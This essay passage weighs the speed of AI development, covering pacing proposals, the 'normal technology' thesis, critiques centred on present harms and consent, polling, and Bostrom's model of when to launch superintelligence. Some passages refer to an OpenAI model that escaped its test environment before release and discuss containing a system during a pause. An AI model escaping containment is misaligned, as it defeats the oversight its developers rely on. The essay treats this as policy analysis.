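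The more serious criticism is that pacing protects the companies already in the lead. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden a small startup. But if all the leaders slow down together, none has to fear that another will overtake it, and they keep the most capable models for themselves.

In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed the reverse: the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard said that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. Wide access could also make misuse easier. His worry about power still applies, because Anthropic's own researchers can use a new model to build its successor after two weeks, while the public may have to wait much longer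 for any access. Longer waiting periods for internal use would reduce that advantage, as would early access for outside safety researchers.

Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather spread it as widely as possible. Other accelerationists have a reason to accept some pacing. Andreessen blames excessive caution for the lack of nuclear power, and a serious AI accident could produce a similar reaction, with bans that last for decades. A few months' delay would be a small sacrifice to avoid that. This argument depends on the quality of the safety work that companies do in those months, and it does not justify continuing a slowdown after the danger has passed.

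## Objections to the trade-off itself

Accelerationists, supporters of precaution and most people in between weigh AI's benefits against its dangers. Some critics reject this approach because they think that nobody can estimate the benefits and dangers well enough, or that taking the risk would be unjustified even if a reliable estimate showed a net benefit.

### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic policies, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They don't use the word to mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

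They distinguish inventing better AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting organizations to use them. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns also slow this work. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

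If this is right, a year's delay at the frontier holds back fewer benefits than accelerationists think, because most organizations are nowhere near using the models they already have. But a slowdown also reduces risk less, because in Narayanan and Kapoor's view the dangers, like the benefits, come mainly from using AI rather than inventing it.

They also reject expected-value calculations about AI risk. An insurer can price car insurance using records of many past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It is even uncertain whether a given policy would raise or lower risk. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates power and denies useful tools to people defending computer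 networks.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help no matter whose view of AI turns out to be right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They call the general aim resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it.

Their doubts about the probabilities are fair, but governments still have to weigh benefits against risks. A government that pays for resilience instead of restricting models, for example, has judged that resilience will probably be enough. Such decisions don't always need a precise probability. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a year's delay was worthwhile across a tenfold range of estimates.

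### The thesis in 2026

The economic half of the thesis has held up fairly well. In the spring of 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepted that growth and employment still looked much as they would with any other general-purpose technology. Their reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), concedes that slow adoption, though it protects workers from sudden mass unemployment, does not protect anyone from an attacker, who can use a new model immediately.

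Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful because of the history of cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than unaided people at finding some kinds of software flaws, yet people have used them mainly for defense. They argue that restricting models would delay attackers by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. They would use that time to strengthen the weak defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids. Most supporters of precaution would welcome this, though a delay of a few months could still help a hospital that hasn't yet fixed its software.

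The concession seems to apply to misaligned AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that no organization would give an AI system power over important decisions until it had behaved reliably in less important ones. But the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment had not been released. If a system causes harm before its release, the slow stages of adoption that are supposed to reveal its faults come too late.

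The thesis itself allows for one exception, recursive self-improvement. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct unless and until such a discontinuity occurs. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously, but still think human institutions will set the pace at which society changes.

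Evidence is mixed on whether the exception is arriving. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR stressed that this was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI, is also "no".

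Kapoor and colleagues think AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check is pulling further ahead of its performance on open-ended ones. That would explain how AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, since a program can verify the proof, while still doing poor independent research. This is only partly reassuring, because much of the work of building AI is also easy to check. For example, developers can measure whether new code makes a training run cheaper.

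In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable predictions that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They gave little weight to experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The second prediction is therefore so narrow that an AI system could beat every professional fundraiser without proving it wrong, even though that system would be a much more powerful persuader than their general view of human ability suggests.

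### Harms that already exist

Other critics think that the debate about superintelligence distracts from the people whom AI is already harming. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems. They argue that optimists and pessimists both treat a speculative machine as a settled fact. The debate then focuses on how to align a system that is supposedly coming anyway and neglects what kinds of AI people want.

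Müller and Spielkamp also object to the mathematics. On the impersonal view, a wrongful arrest or a polluted water supply could never matter next to even a 1% chance of preventing extinction. They reply that some rights can't be traded like quantities, so a benefit elsewhere cannot simply cancel their violation. They add that such calculations give more weight to disasters with short, easily modeled causal chains. Abuses of rights might weaken democracy, for example, and a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate against some later threat to everyone's survival. That path is plausible, but it gets far less attention than misaligned AI.

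This is a good criticism of arguments that depend on huge future populations. It is much weaker against a case for caution that counts only people alive today, as the earlier break-even calculation does. The charge of treating superintelligence as inevitable fits some company executives better than people who want to ban it.

Müller and Spielkamp suspect that distant risks suit companies. Profits are safe as long as AI stays controllable, and they no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can also fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding blame for the harm its products do now. This may explain why some executives prefer to talk about extinction, but regulators could deal with both present harms and distant risks. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants could check models for discrimination as well as for attempts to escape.

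Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future should be a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build AGI through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability. The history may help explain some attitudes in the industry, but an idea's origins are not evidence of whether it is true. They argue more convincingly that nobody can fully test a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas testers can check whether a system for reading X-rays works. They therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which is close to what many supporters of precaution propose.

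In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) also argues that panic about rogue minds and utopian hype are equally misleading metaphors that derail the law. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over the policy debate at least once a year since the 2023 pause letter. But the most recent occasion followed the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which was an actual event and a present harm, so even someone who cared only about accountability would want to investigate it.

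The debate about how fast to develop AI can also hide a choice about what kind to develop. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and Narayanan complain that most of the AI industry aims to automate human labor completely, and they want more research on systems that make people better at their jobs. A government could encourage such systems without slowing development, and a slowdown that left the industry's aim unchanged would only postpone the loss of jobs.

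### Who gains and who bears the risk

Comparing total lives saved and lost also ignores how the gains and losses are distributed. Extinction would kill everyone, but a new treatment may reach only people whose countries can afford it. Suppose that the 10 million deaths a year that superintelligence would prevent, in the example used earlier, would all have occurred in rich countries with a billion people between them. A year's delay that cut the chance of extinction by half a percentage point would save 5 million people in those countries in expectation, but 10 million others there would die during the delay. Among the other 7 billion people, it would save 35 million in expectation and cause no extra deaths. The world as a whole should therefore wait, but a rich government that counted only its own citizens would go ahead.

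In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to a share of the benefits. They begin with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The forceps might have saved women and babies who died in that time. Volvo let every carmaker use the three-point seat belt that its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

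Gabriel and Kasirzadeh support their claim with several arguments, and admit that none of them is decisive alone. One is that people who lack food or medicine have a human right to help, and whoever controls a powerful technology may be best placed to provide it. That argument no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met, but another, based on luck, still does. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and did nothing to deserve that higher risk. Critics can agree that this is unfair and still deny that AI companies have a duty to correct it.

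Another argument is that AI companies owe something in return because they rely on centuries of accumulated science and train their models on enormous amounts of public writing. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people don't normally owe anything for benefits that simply come their way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers actively use public knowledge on an industrial scale to make money, rather than passively receiving it.

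They also cite Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared in 2026, as one of the writers who base human rights on the dignity or value of human life. They cite him again for the Catholic doctrine of the universal destination of goods, which holds that the earth's resources belong in some sense to everyone. On this view, a fisherman on a remote island has a claim to some of AI's benefits even if he contributed nothing to its invention, because chips and power plants use resources that were partly his.

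These arguments can support speed as well as caution. Poor countries have the most preventable deaths, so a delay might hurt the poor most if companies would share the benefits. Otherwise, the poor would be risking their lives for other people's gains. The case for going faster therefore depends partly on promises to share, which so far are only promises. About 2 billion people still lack internet access.

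### The argument from consent

Fair shares would still leave a complaint. Two people who stood to gain equally from superintelligence could disagree about whether to risk their lives for it, and a developer who went ahead would be deciding for both of them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the right to benefit from a technology from the right to a say in how it is governed. The argument for the second right, applied to superintelligence, runs as follows:

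1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their agreement, even if they would probably gain.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone alive to such a risk.
3. Most people have not agreed to it.
4. So nobody may build it, however good the odds.

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation has a 90% chance of saving the patient's life. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery seems much weaker given this need for consent, because the surgeon would be operating on 8 billion patients at once, many of whom feel well.

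Taken literally, the first premise forbids far too much, including driving, because every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death without asking them. An ambulance driver exposes them to a larger risk to save somebody else. People accept these risks because the risk to each pedestrian is tiny, anyone might need an ambulance one day, and elected legislatures make the traffic laws. Superintelligence would have to meet similar conditions, and a 1% chance of killing everyone is not tiny.

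Accelerationists can reply that people who die while waiting for a cure didn't agree to the delay either. If every policy that leads to deaths needs the consent of those who might die, no policy is permissible, including a ban. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution had the same form.

Whether this reply works depends on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated it with two rescues. In the first, a driver hurries to save five people from drowning and therefore can't save a sixth person somewhere else. In the second, the driver can reach the five only by running over a man who is trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people think only the first rescue is permissible. On this view, a developer whose system kills people has harmed them, while a developer who holds back has only failed to save people from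 diseases it did not cause.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in itself. James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who arrives intending to do the same, finds the child already drowning, and watches. The second man seems just as bad. If Rachels is right, deaths that result from delaying AI count as much as deaths that AI causes. But both men are so wicked that their motives may hide a difference that matters in ordinary cases.

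A ban also complicates the argument because a government that imposes one stops other people from helping. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done something much worse than someone who stays on the beach. Still, a police officer may stop Foot's driver from running over the trapped man, even though five people will drown as a result. A ban is more like stopping the driver if building superintelligence seriously endangers people who haven't agreed to it, and more like holding back the lifeguard if the danger is negligible. So the dispute about consent depends on the size of the risk, which the argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

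People who accept the distinction can also give it a weight instead of treating it as absolute. If causing a death counts as ten times as bad as allowing one, the cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay in the earlier example falls from 0.125 percentage points to 0.0125. This makes caution much easier to defend, but it still requires weighing the benefits against the risks.

The consent argument therefore does not justify a veto regardless of the odds. Requiring unanimous agreement would let one person block anything, and infants can't agree to anything. The argument is much stronger when applied to who should decide. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A developer's belief that its superintelligence will be safe enough is just as controversial, and acting on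 it would have much worse consequences for everyone else. Private companies should not make that decision alone. The Statement on Superintelligence reflects this idea by demanding strong public support as well as scientific consensus.

### What the public thinks

Opinion polls come closest to an answer from the people at risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) presents a September survey of US adults, published by a research center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly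 fewer said so of competing with China, the administration's main reason for moving quickly.

Fear of extinction also seems widespread. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found more negative than positive views in each, so the result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

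The wording of the questions still limits what these answers mean. Someone who is "somewhat" concerned about human survival may not want to give up anything to protect it. Someone who says "too fast" may fear extinction or unemployment. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. Neither question asked people to choose between a later cure and a smaller risk, which is the choice a slowdown involves. Most of the 64% who think AI is moving too fast have no special knowledge of the subject, so their opinion is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

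The polls undermine any claim that the American public has tacitly accepted the gamble. But even if opinion changed, a favorable poll would not amount to consent. A patient consents to a particular operation after hearing what it involves, and a majority of patients cannot consent on behalf of the rest.

Opinion also differs between countries. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous (*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, 2026). An American vote to halt superintelligence would delay it for many people abroad who might want it sooner, while a vote to build it would expose everyone to a risk that only Americans had voted for.

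## The cost of delay for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from aging and disease. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, people alive today have a strong interest in getting it soon, and an equally strong interest in not dying from it. Bostrom's February 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence examines in detail how to balance these interests. It takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist.

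### The operation and the simple test

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He therefore compares building it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because a player who walks away from that game is safe. Without surgery, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. Surgery brings a much larger risk of dying on the operating table, but many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

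The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

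(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) · 60 > 40, and the threshold would be 33%. That is still an enormous risk to accept, but the 97% threshold is much higher because it assumes that superintelligence would cure aging.

Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. Replying to comments on the forum LessWrong, he said the test shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. The test also leaves out launching later, when it is safer, which is the option most supporters of a delay want.

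### When to stop waiting

To include that option, let m0 be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch and m1 the yearly risk after a successful one. Let p be the remaining risk that a launch would kill everyone, and let safety work reduce p at a yearly rate k. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives for 1/m years on average, so launching now gives people (1 − p)/m1 more years in expectation. If they wait for a short time dt instead, three things change:

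- They live through the wait, which adds dt years.
- Safety work cuts the risk by kp·dt, which adds kp·dt/m1 years.
- A share m0·dt of them die before the launch, which costs m0·dt·(1 − p)/m1 years.

Multiplying everything by m1 and dividing by dt shows that waiting is better as long as

m1 + kp > m0(1 − p)

Solving for p, people should keep waiting while the risk is high and launch when it has fallen to

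p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

The first appendix of Bostrom's paper has the same rule in the form of a best launch date. If the risk today is p0, the best date is

t* = (1/k) · ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)]

years from now. By then the risk has fallen to p0·e^(−k·t*), which equals p*, so the two versions agree.

For people with 40 years of life left, the annual risk of death before AI is launched (m0) is 1/40, or 2.5%. If their annual risk after a successful launch (m1) is 0.07% and the risk from launching falls by 10% a year (k), they should launch once that risk is down to about 19% (p*). If it starts at 50%, they should wait about nine and a half years. If it starts at only 15%, they should launch at once, because waiting would lower their life expectancy.

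The table gives the best wait for other cases. Bostrom assumes the risk falls by 10% each year, slightly faster than a continuous rate of 10%, so the wait in the example becomes 9.4 years. One entry corrects a misprint that a LessWrong commenter found by rebuilding the model.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
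| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting a year gains people almost nothing, so they may as well launch while more of them are alive to benefit. With no progress at all, p* is 97%, as in the simple test. When progress is very fast, people should wait for a much lower risk, but they soon reach it. Long waits are favored at intermediate rates of progress, when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

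The results also depend heavily on m0, the assumed annual death rate, and 2.5% seems too high for delays of a few years. That rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, a little under 0.8% a year, p* falls from 19% to about 6.5%. A starting risk of 15% would then justify waiting several years rather than launching immediately. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but only slowly over the first decade.

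Binder's 2021 model, a forerunner that Bostrom cites, compares the one-time risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits. If that background risk is m a year and the risk from AI falls at a rate of k a year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it launches when the risk from AI has fallen to m/(m + k). This is almost the same formula as the one for a person's death, but extinction is much less likely in any given year. If m is 0.1% and k is 10%, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is down to about 1%.

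### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then adds several complications, and one example shows their effects: a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Before they are added, the best wait in this example is 9.4 years.

The first is discounting, which means valuing a year of life less simply because it comes later. If people discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, rather than 35 times as much. The threshold in the simple test falls from 97% to 44%, and the best wait rises to 11.3 years.

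Life after superintelligence might also be better, with less illness and poverty. If it were twice as good, the best wait would fall to 6.7 years. But no matter how good it might be, people should not launch at a 50% risk while the risk is falling by 10% a year, because a short wait would give them a better chance of reaching that life.

Extra years may also matter less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He uses estimates from health economics that twice as many years are worth only about 1.7 times as much. This raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, when the remaining risk is still about 21%. It is uncertain whether these estimates, which are based on ordinary lifespans, apply to lives lasting centuries.

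All these results are averages, and people of different ages have very different interests. An eighty-year-old with a 10% chance of dying this year would want to launch at any risk below about 50%. A healthy twenty-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, the same as after a successful launch, so for the moment they lose almost nothing by waiting.

Many ethicists would give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people can still expect fewer remaining years on average.

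If a life of about seventy years is already complete, however, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch of superintelligence, and the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people value late years less because those years now bring pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Many old people value their remaining time highly even under present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

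His reply is persuasive about the value of old people's lives, but the argument from priority for the worst off also requires that the cures reach the worst off. One commenter under Bostrom's post imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. The average life expectancy of 8 billion people would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and almost no risk would be worth taking.

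### Fast at first, slow at the end

Developers can't launch superintelligence today, and safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the time before an AGI is ready to deploy from a pause afterwards, when its developers hold it back. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of weaker related systems, and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow later as they ran out of easy problems.

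In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 39% when AGI arrives. During the pause that follows, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year or less after that. With that starting risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the two periods of faster decline are over, and it lowers the risk to about 20%.

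Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. In this scenario, they should skip the five years entirely, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26%. This is why he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is as high as 80%, however, they should not hurry at all, and they should pause for 2.2 years.

The case for pausing seems stronger than the case for hurrying. Hurrying adds six percentage points to the risk of extinction in order to launch five years earlier. At the actual death rate, about 4% of people now alive would die in those five years. Judged only by lives saved, hurrying is therefore not worth the risk to them. The case for it depends on discounting the future and on expecting life to become much better. Pausing at the end makes sense with or without those assumptions, as long as researchers learn fastest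 once they have the system.

The model also puts all the danger at the moment of launch. Bostrom acknowledges that companies may release such systems gradually, with no single launch, and thinks the same considerations would still apply. But a system can be dangerous before its release, like the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. A developer that hurried to build a far more capable system and then paused to study it would be depending on containing it for more than a year. If containment is doubtful, people have more reason to do safety work before the system exists.

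Bostrom also considers other dangers during the pause. AI that falls just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. If such dangers doubled the death rate, the best pause would usually be shorter.

Developers could also test the system during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch. Bostrom models a crude test that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Such a test can reveal a very high risk but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, when the starting risk is unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years because developers can launch sooner if the system keeps passing. Testing has no benefit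 if developers launch regardless of the results.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are currently a few months, less than the 1.3 years his own scenario calls for. A longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate, and he worries that a government ban could become permanent because people might postpone the launch each time the date arrived.

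The model itself doesn't have this flaw. One commenter suspected that a calculation favoring a three-year wait today might favor another three years when people repeat it next year, but the risk will have fallen by then, and the wait ends when the risk reaches p*.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for hurrying assumes that people will go on dying at about the present rate until superintelligence arrives. If ordinary medicine halved that rate, m0, to 1.25%, p* would fall from 19% to about 10%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would rise from nine and a half years to more than fifteen. If medicine lowered m0 to m1, p* would be zero, and longer lives would be no reason to launch while the risk was still falling.

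Bostrom accepts this. If people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, it might be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because they would face less risk of death over the whole wait than they now face in ten years. A firm expectation of the treatment would be enough to change how long it made sense to wait, even before anyone had received it.

He also calculates the best pause if the death rate fell to m1 as soon as AGI became available. If AGI were available now and the starting risk were 50%, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. The best pause stays finite partly because people still want the better life sooner.

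A commenter on LessWrong objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he models safety progress in great detail. This is a serious gap because the main tables assume a constant death rate. If large advances against aging are expected within 30 years, the best wait is considerably longer than the tables suggest. Bostrom gave no probability when he replied to a similar comment. He agreed that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait, but said that progress so far has been slow and that expensive treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. He added that AI short of AGI might speed up the research, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible.

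He was more skeptical about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone has signed up.

### The people and wishes left out

The other main objections are ethical. Olle Haggstrom finds the focus on existing people very strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work, including the well-known 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", helped found the movement to protect future generations. Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from one particular moral view.

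Bostrom said on LessWrong that he does not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has influence according to its plausibility, so it is worth working out how the view would vote. This approach is reasonable, and the paper states that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Still, its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only for people already alive. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

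Even someone who cares only about existing people might reject the calculation, because it measures how long and how well they live but mostly ignores what else they want. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, listed some of these wishes: that their children have happy lives, that the world not end, and that they live in a world they understand. Haggstrom thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life that carried even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse.

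Bostrom has an answer for two of these wishes. He thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because old people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. He also expects AI to help people understand the world, which already baffles most of them. The wish for humanity to continue is harder for him to answer because no comparable wish offsets it. He says it belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has put off. But people alive today hold this wish, so a person-affecting view that respects their preferences has to include it.

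It is uncertain how much people care about this. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they served current citizens than all possible future people, and points to the debts they leave behind. One critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the most direct way did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. None of this shows that people would be indifferent to extinction.

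Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly addresses this. He says that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still work out the odds to inform it. This defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a developer to act on it.

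Bostrom says in a footnote that x in the simple test can also stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. A commenter pointed out that, by this test, a 97% chance of extinction is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, yet it at least leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the test does not show either option to be acceptable, and that killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. But the distinction between doing and allowing harm is awkward for him to use, because it also counts against a company that launches a superintelligence.

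The model also assumes that every failure kills everyone. A misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, and Bostrom notes that this would make a higher risk of misalignment tolerable. But one commenter feared an outcome worse than death, in which a few powerful people control an obedient AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are at all likely, people should wait longer than the model suggests.

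Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. The commenter who rebuilt the model asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for that purpose. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people who care only about their own lifespan is eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait eleven years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%, compared with about 19% after eight months. Waiting five years would shorten their life expectancy by only about 2% and reduce the risk to 12%.

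## What future generations add to the argument

The best-known argument from the interests of future generations begins as an argument for speed. Bostrom made it more than twenty years before his model of timing for existing people.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are heating empty space with energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people with good lives. Each year that humanity delays settling space, some of that energy is lost forever. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars, and that an average star could support 10^10 people. The supercluster could therefore hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, a year's delay loses 10^21 potential lives, and a second's delay loses more than ten trillion.

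The numbers are much larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom used an estimate that one star could power 10^42 calculations a second, while a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds. Each second of delay would lose about 10^29 lives, so speeding up technology by one second would seem to do more good than any charity ever has.

Bostrom then reverses the argument. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today can probably change the date of space settlement only by years or decades. Suppose the settled future lasts a billion years, or 10^7 centuries, with 10^23 people in each:

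- The whole future contains 10^7 × 10^23 = 10^30 lives.
- Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 0.01 × 10^30 = 10^28 lives in expectation.
- A year's delay loses 10^21 lives.

Dividing 10^28 by 10^21 gives 10^7, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last longer than a billion. The size of the population cancels out, so the result is the same for digital minds. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, more than a million times smaller than the 0.125 points in the earlier example about people now alive.

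This calculation assumes that waiting is safe. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI, civilization would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting even 10,000 years. If superintelligence would remove those risks, a year's delay is justified only if it cuts the danger from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points, slightly less than 0.125. The two moral views therefore disagree less about the next year than one would expect from the astronomical numbers, but they disagree a lot about when to stop waiting.

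Bostrom's conclusion that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed depends on the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, he wrote, extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a huge disaster but one roughly comparable to world poverty or disease. Future people add little on this view because almost any policy changes who is born. A delay would alter when couples meet and conceive, so different people would be alive in 2300, and none of them could complain that the delay had made them worse off.

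Bostrom also noted in 2003 that some people then alive might survive long enough to enjoy an enormously better future. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. He returned to that possibility in his later timing model.

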